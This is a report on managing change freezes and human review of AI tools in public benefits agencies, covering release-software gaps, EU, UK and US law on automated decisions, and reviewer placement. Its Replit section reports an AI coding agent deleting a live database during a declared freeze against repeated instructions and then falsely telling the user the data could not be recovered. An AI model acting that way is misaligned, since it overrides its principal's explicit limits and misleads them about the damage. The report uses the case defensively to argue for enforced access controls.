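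The order can approve in advance any predictable exceptions, like the January rules, with a date for each. For the rest, someone has to be available to decide. The order should name an approver and a deputy who won't be on vacation the same week, and give a phone number for each. Staff should call both numbers before the freeze starts to make sure they work.

A request for an exception should explain what is wrong, how many people it harms each day, how staff tested the fix and how they would reverse it. The daily figure helps show how much harm a delay would add. If finding an approver took three working days, a fault that adds 25 wrong proposals a day would produce 75 in that time. The person who wrote the fix shouldn't approve it.

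Staff should be able to stop a harmful tool without waiting for anyone. The agency can let the manager on duty switch the tool off or restore the previous version, and require a second person's approval only for new changes. Switching a tool off means slower, manual work and may make applicants wait longer, but an agency can usually recover from a slow day more easily than from hundreds of wrong decisions.

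### Blocking changes in the release software

Release software moves a change from testing into the live system through a series of automated steps called a pipeline. Many of these products can reject changes on set dates, and an agency should turn that feature on. It should also find out what the feature doesn't cover. Harness' documentation describes several gaps in its own block:

- Account administrators can always bypass it. Other users can too if they have permission to override a freeze.
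- It exempts one kind of pipeline, in which an approved edit to a shared file updates the live system.
- It doesn't cover feature flags, which are switches that turn functions on or off in software that staff have already installed.
- If a pipeline is already running when the freeze starts, the current stage finishes. The change could go live after the freeze has officially begun.
- By default, it also blocks an automated pipeline rollback.

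The gap for feature flags could be serious for a benefits tool. If staff store a decision threshold as a flag, someone could change it on New Year's Day without triggering the block. The block also can't stop changes made outside Harness, such as uploading a new manual to the policy library or editing instructions on the supplier's website. The agency has to remove editing rights in each of those places separately.

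The agency should cut the number of administrators to two or three during the freeze. It also needs its own way to spot a bypass. Harness can notify people when it rejects a change, but its documentation lists no such notice for when someone uses override permission to push a change through. A manager could compare completed releases with approved exceptions every morning.

Before the freeze, staff should try to make a harmless change through each route and confirm that it fails.

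### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been using the agent to build an app. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

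Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. These warnings were only text in the model's input, and the agent still had direct access to the live database. SaaStr says that Replit's design at the time made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and live use, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

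The agent then produced a message wrongly stating that Lemkin couldn't recover the data, but he restored it. heise online reports that Lemkin described the app as a demo, though he had lost about 100 hours of work.

Much of the public account comes from Lemkin's own posts. The agent generated text that blamed the deletion on panic, but this doesn't establish why it ran the command, since a language model can write a plausible excuse without any record of the cause. Whatever the cause, an instruction can't enforce a freeze on software that still has permission to make changes.

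Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and live use, and a mode that limits the agent to planning. Published apps now use the live database while the editor works on a development copy, according to Replit's *Development and production*. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

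Few benefits agencies would give a coding agent this much access on purpose, but it could happen by accident, for example if a contractor's agent runs under the contractor's account and inherits all its permissions. At the start of a freeze, the agency should remove write access from every automated account that doesn't need it to process cases. The agency shouldn't rely on an agent's own report of what it changed or what staff can recover.

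### Rehearsing a rollback and keeping a log

A freeze can block the rollback of a failed release. With Harness' default settings, a release that breaks during an active freeze can stay half-installed until the freeze ends or someone with override permission steps in. Customers can ask Harness to exempt automated rollbacks, but an agency that has rehearsed rollbacks only when no freeze was active might never find out that it needs the exemption.

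Staff should practice restoring the previous model, instructions, thresholds and policy library on a test copy with the freeze switched on, then run known cases to confirm that the old outputs return. Each part needs its own restore point. If staff release the January rules and a new extraction model together and then reverse both, the system will go back to applying last year's law.

Restoring the software doesn't correct decisions that the faulty version has already influenced. To correct them, the agency needs a log showing which version handled each case. The log should also record every change and attempted change during the freeze, with the time, the person, the reason and the approver. Under *Statement 35* of Australia's standard, agencies should likewise include the reason for an AI update in their change records.

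The log should be stored where a fault in the tool can't reach it. Yorke lost the raw outputs of the April experiment when the cloud environment that held them was deleted, and had enough data left to analyze only 8 of the 17 original set-ups.

### Lifting the freeze

When the freeze ends, staff should release the held changes one at a time and watch the results after each, to avoid the large batch that MOJ warns about.

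Clearing the backlog after a freeze can take longer than managers expect. Suppose an agency makes 20 changes a month and a fifth of them are high-risk. A six-week freeze would hold back about six high-risk changes. If staff then release one a week, they will only keep pace with new high-risk changes, which also arrive at about one a week, and the backlog will never clear. Releasing two a week would clear it in about six weeks. The agency should also check whether it still needs each held change, since some will be out of date.

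Repairs to faults that are costing people money should go first. New models should usually go last, because they can affect every case and reviewers have to learn what mistakes each new model makes. A new model and the instructions that staff tested with it count as one change, because Yu and colleagues found that the same update could help or hurt depending on the instructions.

*Statement 35* requires Australian agencies to roll out a large change in phases, for example by splitting cases between the old and new versions. At the invented agency, a first batch of one-tenth of cases would be about 50 a day. The changed system must also pass the agency's own accuracy test before staff use it for everyone.

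### Legal duties that a change can trigger

In the European Union, some changes require a new legal assessment. Under the EU AI Act, software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits is high-risk. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. The provider is normally the organization that developed the system or had it developed. But Yorke points out that a public body that builds a tool on a bought-in model may be the provider.

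A "substantial modification" calls for a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. If a tool was approved for reading pay stubs, using it to decide who qualifies for benefits would alter its purpose. A model update would count only if it was outside the original plan and affected compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate than the Act requires. An agency that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it should get legal advice before approving such a change.

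Agencies must suspend use of a high-risk system under certain risk conditions, as Yorke notes, and a freeze order can't override that duty. EU amendments have postponed the high-risk duties, which now begin on December 2, 2027 for benefits systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In the United States, SNAP agencies must notify the federal Food and Nutrition Service before a major change in how they run the program, generally at least 120 days ahead (7 CFR 272.15). Major changes include relying substantially more on automated systems for work that state civil servants used to do. The state must also analyze the likely effects of the change and collect data afterward.

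A tool that took over checks from caseworkers might qualify, but a reworded instruction or a new version of the same model probably wouldn't. To launch such a tool on January 11, the day after its freeze ends, the invented agency would have to give notice by mid-September. Lawyers should check the current text of both laws when the agency plans the freeze, because a missed notice period could delay a launch by months.

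### A freeze order for the invented agency

This order assumes that the state has chosen the hold harmless period and that staff have tested both scheduled exceptions. A real order would give names and phone numbers where this one gives job titles.

| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Reason | Staff absences and a peak in applications |
| High-risk freeze | November 30, 2026, 8 a.m., to January 10, 2027, midnight |
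| Full freezes | December 24–27 and December 31–January 3 |
| Parts covered | Model versions, instructions, policy library, thresholds, eligibility rules and the reviewer's screen, for SNAP and Medicaid |
| High-risk changes | A new model, new instructions, a different threshold, a revised eligibility rule, or any change to a part that has failed before |
| Other changes | Tuesdays, 9–11 a.m., with two staff watching until 5 p.m. |
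| Scheduled exceptions | December 8: fix for the weekly-pay mistake. December 15: Medicaid work-requirement rules and manual, active for applications received from January 1 |
| Urgent exceptions | Security fixes, court orders, changes in law, and faults that are harming applicants |
| Approver | The operations director, or the deputy director if there is no answer within 30 minutes. Nobody approves their own change |
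| Emergency stop | The duty manager may switch off a tool or restore its previous version without approval, and must tell the approver within an hour |
| Blocking | By 8 a.m. on November 30, the security lead turns on the release block, locks feature flags and supplier settings, and removes write access from coding agents. Three administrators keep override rights |
| Supplier | Confirms in writing that it will not replace or retire the pinned versions before February 28 |
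| Rollback | Staff rehearse on November 24 with the block switched on |
| Log | Staff record every change, attempt and override. The duty manager compares the log with completed releases each working day |
| Lifting the freeze | From January 12, one high-risk change each Tuesday and Thursday. Repairs go first and new models last |
| Stays locked | The setting that prevents Medicaid denials based only on the work requirement, through June 30, 2027 |

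## What the law requires of human review in benefits decisions

A benefits agency can usually decide when to freeze a system, but it has less freedom over human review. The European Union restricts decisions that software makes alone, and from December 2027 it will also regulate how people oversee the software. The United Kingdom now allows many such decisions if people can challenge them. In the United States, federal rules limit who may decide SNAP and Medicaid cases and give people who disagree with a decision the right to a hearing. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

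### The EU AI Act

Point 5(a) of the AI Act's Annex III, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies tools as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services" or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such benefits and services.

A tool can be high-risk even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples that match most of the tools in the cashier's case:

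| What the tool does | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a decision to a caseworker | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags applications with possible inaccuracies or fraud | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about one application | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Supplies facts, such as an applicant's age, or summarizes medical reports | Exempt | The task is narrow, and the caseworker must review the information |
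| Chooses which office or worker handles an application | Outside point 5(a) | It does not evaluate eligibility |

The tool that reads the cashier's pay stubs could be exempt if a worker has to check its figures against the images. The case for an exemption is much weaker if the tool enters the figures in the eligibility system and nobody checks them. An agency can therefore avoid the high-risk duties altogether by promising human review, which is a reason to check closely whether the review happens. The Commission's examples and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are guidance, and a court could disagree with them.

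For a high-risk tool, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people overseeing it must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
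- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output.
- Stop the system safely.

The agency is the "deployer", the organization that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about them.

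Neither article clearly requires a person to check each output before it takes effect. An agency could argue that a supervisor who watches the daily denial figures and can stop the tool is overseeing it. The Act does require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera.

The duty on automation bias is also modest, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still miss the dates on the cashier's pay stubs. But Article 14 calls for oversight that is effective and aims to minimize risks to people's rights, so a court might eventually ask for evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. No court has had to decide this because the duties haven't taken effect yet.

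The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply to new benefits tools from December 2, 2027. For tools already in use by that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives public authorities until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. An agency that launches a tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14. The same regulation softened a training duty that already applies. Agencies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

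### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Benefits agencies in the EU already have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing food or housing support would clearly qualify. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally have to rely on the last exception.

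The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. It told OQ her score but wouldn't disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

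The court rejected that division of responsibility and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it when deciding what to do. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The bank might have to explain a score without knowing how it was produced, while SCHUFA, which would know, wouldn't have to explain it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. Any national law that authorizes automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

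If a company scores benefits applicants for fraud risk and the agency turns away nearly everyone above a cutoff, the score might count as the decision, even though a caseworker signs every refusal. This is less certain if the company works purely on the agency's instructions, because the agency could then demand an explanation of the score itself, and the gap that worried the court might not arise. The judgment also doesn't establish how heavily an agency must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it.

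The rate at which reviewers accept a tool's proposals doesn't show by itself whether they rely on it heavily. Reviewers at the invented agency accept 96% of the tool's proposals, but 95% of all its proposals are correct, so perfect reviewers would accept almost as many. The share of incorrect proposals they catch is better evidence of whether they exercise their own judgment.

In guidelines they revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities expect the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. They do not accept a token gesture as human involvement. The guidelines do not bind courts.

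Article 22 could still change. The Commission proposed changing it as part of a wider reform of digital law, but a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that proposal, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the omission.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

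The new rules treat a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The Act does not say how much involvement is meaningful, though an organization must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make more specific rules.

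If software alone makes a significant decision about someone, the organization must tell that person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are tighter when the decision uses sensitive data, including health data. Without the person's explicit consent, the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. A disability claim would therefore face stricter limits than a claim that depends only on wages.

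In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefits decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. This helps show that the law authorizes automated decisions, but it doesn't remove the safeguards or prove a substantial public interest.

The ICO's detailed guidance is the best indication of what "meaningful" requires. The ICO updated its draft on March 31, 2026 (*What is ADM?*, 2026), and opened a consultation. The draft keeps the ICO's long-standing view of human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Under that view, a person must actively review the output before it takes effect and have real discretion to change it.

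The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules set by people. This exclusion could apply to the conventional software that calculates the cashier's benefit, but probably not to an AI tool that interprets her documents without such rules. An agency should check for a final version before relying on either point.

Organizations have interpreted the requirement differently so far. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

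### Hearings and merit staff in the United States

No general federal law requires a person to review an AI output before it affects someone's benefits. The main constitutional protection is a hearing later in the process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer people this hearing before it ends their welfare payments. Recipients must get timely notice that states the reasons, and at the hearing they can present evidence, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial person who did not make the original decision must then decide from the evidence and explain the result.

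The Court limited this protection six years later. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop Social Security disability payments before a full hearing, partly because eligibility doesn't depend on financial need. The Court has also never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional rights as people already receiving benefits. Federal rules fill much of that gap by giving SNAP and Medicaid applicants the right to a hearing if the agency turns them down.

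Courts can also examine the tool itself. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge in Idaho ruled in 2016 that a formula for setting Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The formula used ordinary statistics, but the judge's reasoning could also apply to AI.

Federal law requires states to hire through a merit system, a civil-service system that selects people for their ability, when they fill the jobs of deciding which households qualify for SNAP. Under 7 CFR 272.4, these employees must also conduct the required interviews, so a state can't simply hand either task to a contractor. Software that issued denials by itself would be hard to reconcile with this rule. A decision that AI proposes and a civil servant accepts probably complies, because the rule specifies who must decide but not how carefully.

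The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) addressed bots and AI in a January 2024 memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*. The agency can withdraw or replace a memo without changing the law, and federal AI policy has changed a great deal since then, so a state should ask its FNS regional office to confirm in writing which guidance applies. The merit-staff rule doesn't depend on the memo, but Congress could change the rule, and some lawmakers have proposed letting contractors help with certification when states are short of staff.

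Medicaid has a similar rule but leaves more room for automation. Under 42 CFR 431.10, a state's Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency with merit-based personnel standards. But the state must renew people's coverage from reliable data it already has whenever it can, without asking them for anything, and software handles many of these renewals. This makes automatic approvals much easier to defend than automatic denials, because a state must consider every other basis for eligibility before ending someone's coverage.

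The closest American equivalent to the EU's oversight duties is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as one about access to benefits. Agencies must test such a system before use, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, and offer timely human review to people who appeal. A senior official can waive these requirements in writing.

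The memo binds only federal agencies, so it applies to the Social Security Administration but not to a state running SNAP. State offices make many of the first medical decisions on disability claims for the Social Security Administration, and it is less clear whether the memo covers a tool that one of those offices buys for its own use.

### A denial approved in ten seconds

Suppose the cashier earns $900 every two weeks, but the extraction tool records it as weekly pay. Her monthly income then appears as $3,870 instead of $1,935. SNAP's standard income limit for a family of three is roughly $3,000 a month, so the AI tool proposes a denial. The caseworker is a trained civil servant with full power to reject the proposal, but approves it ten seconds later without opening the pay stubs.

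The same facts have different consequences under each law:

| Law | Likely result | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once its duties begin | One hasty approval is probably not a breach. If the workload makes ten seconds normal, the agency is arguably not giving reviewers the support they need | How effective oversight has to be |
| GDPR | The decision is probably solely automated, and unlawful unless a law authorizes it with safeguards | How much checking counts as human involvement |
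| UK law | There is probably no meaningful human involvement. The denial can still be lawful if the agency provides the safeguards | Where the ICO's final guidance and the courts will draw the line |
| US rules for SNAP | The agency has probably met the merit-staff rule. It must send the cashier a notice and hold a hearing if she asks for one | Whether someone who only clicks "approve" has really certified the case |

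The time spent on a review doesn't answer any of these questions by itself. One caseworker could spot this mistake in ten seconds if the screen showed the two pay dates next to the word "weekly", while another might spend ten minutes on the wrong document. A log of which documents the caseworker opened would be more useful evidence, although opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it.

A UK agency could break the law here without realizing it. If managers believe the caseworker's click counts as meaningful involvement, they may never set up the safeguards for automated decisions. The cashier would then get neither a real review nor the safeguards meant to replace it.

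In the US, whether the cashier can spot the error depends largely on whether the notice shows that the agency counted $900 a week or only that her income is too high. If she asks for a hearing, the hearing officer has to look at the pay stubs, because accepting the extracted figure would repeat the error.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two problems. First, research suggests that people often can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because officials can answer concerns about mistakes by pointing to the reviewer. When a mistake gets through, the blame falls on a caseworker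 who had little chance of catching it, instead of on the people who bought or built the tool.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, makes a similar point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all, although humans don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it may be unclear how a model reached its result. The EU's exemption for fact-finding tools is an example of the risk Green describes, since it relies on caseworkers' review without requiring proof that they catch mistakes.

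Imperfect review can still help. Reviewers at the invented agency reduce wrong decisions from 500 a month to 300. But this doesn't fully answer Green, because the agency might not have adopted the tool if it hadn't promised to review the outputs. It is fairer to compare the 300 errors with the number the agency made before it had the tool. If caseworkers working without AI got 400 cases a month wrong, the tool and its reviewers are an improvement, but if they got 200 wrong, the promise of review has helped to make decisions worse.

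The law could require an agency to show that its reviewers catch enough mistakes before it counts them as a safeguard. Green proposes something similar. He would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all and support any plan for human oversight with evidence, then submit both to public review before adoption. He therefore objects mainly to rules that assume oversight works.

Testing human review takes money and staff time that a small agency may not have. Reviewers may also be more careful during a test than usual, so an agency would have to repeat the tests during normal work. These problems seem manageable when the alternative is to rely on human review that nobody has tested.

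The AI Act will require public agencies to describe their human oversight in an impact assessment before they first use a high-risk tool, but a description can be accurate even if the oversight doesn't work. M-25-21 requires agencies to test the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. An agency can set a stricter standard by requiring reviewers to pass a test with deliberately inserted errors before it lets the tool propose real denials.

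## Where to place the human reviewer

A reviewer can correct only the mistakes that reach her, however well she does on a test. An agency's decision about where to place human review therefore also determines which mistakes nobody will look for.

The table compares five designs at the invented agency, which decides 10,000 cases a month and would get 500 of them wrong if nobody checked. The hours include only time spent checking. They are based on invented figures, except for the five minutes per flag, which is an assumption in Chohlas-Wood's simulation.

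| Design | What the reviewer sees | Errors that reach nobody | Review time a month | Who is harmed by a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker decides with AI advice | The whole file, plus the advice | Facts missing from the file, and bad chatbot answers that stop people applying | 833 hours (5 minutes for each of 10,000 cases) | The household if it gets too little or nothing, taxpayers if it gets too much |
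| AI flags errors in a caseworker's decision before payment | One specific mismatch | Errors without a flag, and wrongful denials if the tool reads only cases awaiting payment | 33 hours (5 minutes for each of 400 flags) | The same people, plus households that the agency wrongly turns away |
| AI approves clear cases and people review possible denials | Proposed denials and unclear cases | Wrong amounts and wrong approvals among the clear cases | 375 hours (15 minutes for each of 1,500 cases) | Underpaid households, and taxpayers |
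| Staff audit a sample afterward | Everything about a few cases, including a new interview | Errors outside the sample | 300 hours (3 hours for each of 100 cases) | Every household with an error, at least until the audit |
| A person reviews only on appeal | Cases in which someone objects | Errors that people don't notice or can't contest, and nearly all overpayments | 100 hours (4 hours for each of 25 appeals) | Households, especially those least able to appeal |

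The hours don't rank the designs. Review on appeal takes little time mainly because so few errors ever reach a person.

### A caseworker decides with AI advice

Missouri's Department of Social Services uses AI as an administrative assistant, and trained caseworkers make every final eligibility decision, according to AI Magazine (2026), a trade publication. The Beacon (2026) reports that the state says AI could help with document processing, data matching and customer service.

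In this design, a caseworker reviews every case, so in principle she can catch any mistake the file reveals. But she starts from what the software gives her. Suppose a data-matching tool adds another woman's wages to the cashier's file because their names and birth dates are similar. The caseworker sees an official record and has little reason to doubt it. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) points out that applicants are better placed than staff to spot a bad match, because they know which records aren't theirs. An agency could show applicants the matched records before it decides.

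The caseworker's authority also covers only the decision. AI Magazine describes chatbots planned for summer 2026 that would resolve people's questions before staff need to step in. Missouri is one of three states, with Arkansas and Oklahoma, that plan to have AI interact directly with people on Medicaid, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*. Caseworkers won't see a chatbot's wrong answers unless someone reads the transcripts.

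This design takes the most staff time of any in the table, and new paperwork rules in Missouri have made each case longer. Since October 1, SNAP applicants there have had to document housing costs, childcare expenses and assets, according to KCUR's *Missourians now have more paperwork to qualify for SNAP benefits* (2026). Households could previously state their expenses without proof. Christine Woody of Empower Missouri, an advocacy group, expects the change to create more errors in a department that already struggles with its workload. That is a prediction, and the extra documents could also help, since a tool or a caseworker could compare a rent receipt with the rent on the form. But the comparison takes staff time. At the invented agency, four more minutes of reading per case would add 667 hours a month.

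Software can give caseworkers bad advice even without machine learning. A Dutch city uses a program called Avola, which applies written welfare rules to a case and advises the caseworker on eligibility. One badly coded rule could give every caseworker in the city the same wrong advice. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, asked eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map what could go wrong. The hazards included denial of benefits and people being unable to contest wrong decisions, though the study doesn't measure how often either happens.

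### AI flags errors before payment

Michigan's health department uses AI after a caseworker has done the first assessment. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March that staff could review relatively few cases by hand, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The AI tool reads a case line by line before the state pays, and helps staff focus on the cases most likely to contain an error.

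Knezek said the department had done 17,500 of these reads in three months. In about 1,500 reads, the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $100 a read, he told Michigan Public in *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. It isn't clear whether those 1,500 were the only reads that turned up a problem or just the ones the department had counted. A bigger problem is that the errors are only "potential", and the figures don't show how many a caseworker confirmed. They also don't show how many errors the tool missed, or how many of those it found were underpayments.

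The ACLU of Michigan has requested the department's records on the tool. Phil Mayer, one of its attorneys, wants to know what evidence the state has that the tool works, and whether it makes mistakes on complicated applications or those from people who speak English as a second language. He also asks whether the state obtained federal approval before it started. The department could answer the questions about accuracy fairly easily by having auditors recheck a random sample of the 17,500 cases, including unflagged ones, and publish the results separately for the groups Mayer mentions.

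Mayer also worries that the state has an incentive to deny benefits in error. A tool that checks only cases awaiting payment would never find a wrongful denial, because a denied application involves no payment. It is unclear from Knezek's published remarks whether Michigan's tool also checks denials. He also spoke of targeting cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are unintentional. Reviewers who take a flag as a sign of fraud may look harder for reasons to cut a benefit than for reasons to raise it.

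### The simulation of preauthorization review

In a simulation published in November 2026, Chohlas-Wood tried to estimate what flags like Michigan's could achieve. The simulation uses federal SNAP audit records from fiscal 2022 to 2024. Each record describes a household's income, expenses and benefits, and any error the auditors found, including where it occurred and what caused it. Chohlas-Wood trained a risk model on the first two years and tested three ways of organizing preauthorization review on 2024 cases from 48 states and Washington, D.C.

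- With risk scores alone, reviewers open the riskiest cases first and search the same categories in each, such as earned income and housing costs.
- With flags alone, they check only the mismatches that the AI reports, starting with the category that has cost their state the most.
- With both, they check all the flags first, in order of each case's risk score, and then search the cases that have no flags.

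The recorded causes determine which errors count as detectable by the simulated AI. A mistyped wage does, but an unreported job does not.

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions start with a payment error rate of at least 6%, the level at which cost-sharing begins. Combined review brings 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Of the 25 jurisdictions where combined review and risk scores alone both succeed, combined review is cheaper in 22. At the median, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much.

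Flags alone are enough in California but not in Massachusetts. In California, they bring the error rate below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores need. In Massachusetts, the rate stays above 6% even after reviewers check every flag, because too many errors don't show in the file. Reviewers there also have to search unflagged cases to find them.

Chohlas-Wood's two assumed rates of 80%, one for flagging detectable errors and one for correcting those flagged, mean that the AI and reviewers together correct 64% of detectable errors:

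0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

Suppose 400 of the invented agency's 500 errors are detectable, and the AI flags 320 of them. Chohlas-Wood assumes 80% of flags identify real errors, so the AI also raises 80 false flags. Reviewers spend 33 hours on the 400 flags and correct 256 errors. That leaves 244 errors: 100 that were undetectable, 80 that the AI didn't flag, and 64 that reviewers saw but failed to correct.

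Nobody has measured either rate for such a system in SNAP. Chohlas-Wood therefore changed the assumptions one at a time and counted how many of the 27 jurisdictions still got below 6%:

| Assumption | Risk scores alone | Flags alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 25 | 19 | 26 |
| AI can detect only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also detect facts that applicants left out or got wrong | 25 | 27 | 27 |
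| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 25 | 17 | 24 |
| Searches without a flag succeed 80% of the time, instead of 50% | 27 | 19 | 27 |

Combined review performs well here, but the tests are less demanding than they appear. The simulation doesn't cover both rates falling to 60% at once, in which case the AI and reviewers would correct only 36% of detectable errors. It also never varies the share of flags that are real. If only 20% were real, the same 320 errors would be spread among 1,600 flags, which would take 133 hours to check. Each false flag can also lead to another document request for an applicant.

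The sevenfold saving is probably too high for some states. In the simulation, searching each category without a flag takes ten minutes, so earned and unearned income take 20. But in one state that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers checked both in under five minutes. Halving the ten minutes cuts the median cost ratio from seven to 3.5, and a further cut would presumably lower it more. The costs also exclude building the AI and connecting it to the state's systems. Still, even the more expensive reviews generally cost much less than the smallest penalty a state would face.

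The public audit file leaves out households that auditors found ineligible, so most states' error rates in it are a few percentage points lower than the official rates. This makes a 6% error rate easier to reach in the simulation than in reality. The simulation also doesn't measure wrongful denials, so a state could match its results exactly and still turn away more eligible families.

### AI approves clear cases and people review possible denials

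Placing reviewers where the system proposes to refuse or end benefits makes more sense for families at risk of a wrongful denial. The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide* recommends this for people already on Medicaid who become subject to the work requirements. If the records clearly show that someone is exempt, for example because she is medically frail, the system sends her case for streamlined approval. The system may not deny or end coverage without human review. The reviewer must be able to see the underlying information and override the system, and must document the decision.

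When data is missing or contradictory, the guide calls for the system to pause, ask for clarification or send the case to a person. It must not deny benefits by default, because records can arrive 30 to 90 days late. This rule would help in a state like Nebraska, where most of the first denials under the work requirement involved missing information. The guide reflects the views of practitioners and doesn't test whether reviewers catch mistakes in the cases sent to them.

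The design suits Medicaid better than SNAP. Medicaid eligibility is mostly a yes-or-no question, whereas a SNAP approval comes with an amount. The tool recorded the cashier's $620 as weekly pay, but she still qualifies, so the system would approve her for about $320 a month too little and no reviewer would open the file. An agency could catch some of these cases by also sending reviewers any approval in which the tool's income figure differs from the one on the application. An agency would also need legal advice before using the design in SNAP, because civil servants have to decide who qualifies.

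States under pressure over payment errors may dislike the design. A manager who cares only about the payment error rate would assign the reviewers to approvals.

### Staff audit a sample afterward

State SNAP auditors see more than any other reviewer because they conduct a new interview, which can reveal facts missing from the case file, such as a second job. But by the time they review a decision, it has already taken effect.

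At the invented agency, a random audit of 100 cases would find about five of the month's 500 errors, and the other 495 households would not be told about theirs. The count is also unreliable from month to month, because auditors could easily find two errors in March and eight in April even if the real error rate stayed the same.

An audit can do more good when it reveals a cause shared by several errors. If two of the five errors come from the same pay-stub layout, staff can search for every case with that layout and correct them all. Audits also supply checked cases for training a risk model and, if the sample is random, can show which errors the other designs miss. Auditors who open only flagged cases won't find the errors the AI failed to flag. The agency should also draw a separate sample of denials, since the federal sample contains none.

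### A person reviews only on appeal

Michigan's unemployment agency left human review to the appeal stage in MiDAS, the system behind its wrongful fraud accusations. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that people could get a human to look at their case only by filing an appeal and appearing before an administrative law judge. She considers even that review meaningless because nobody could explain how the system had reached its result.

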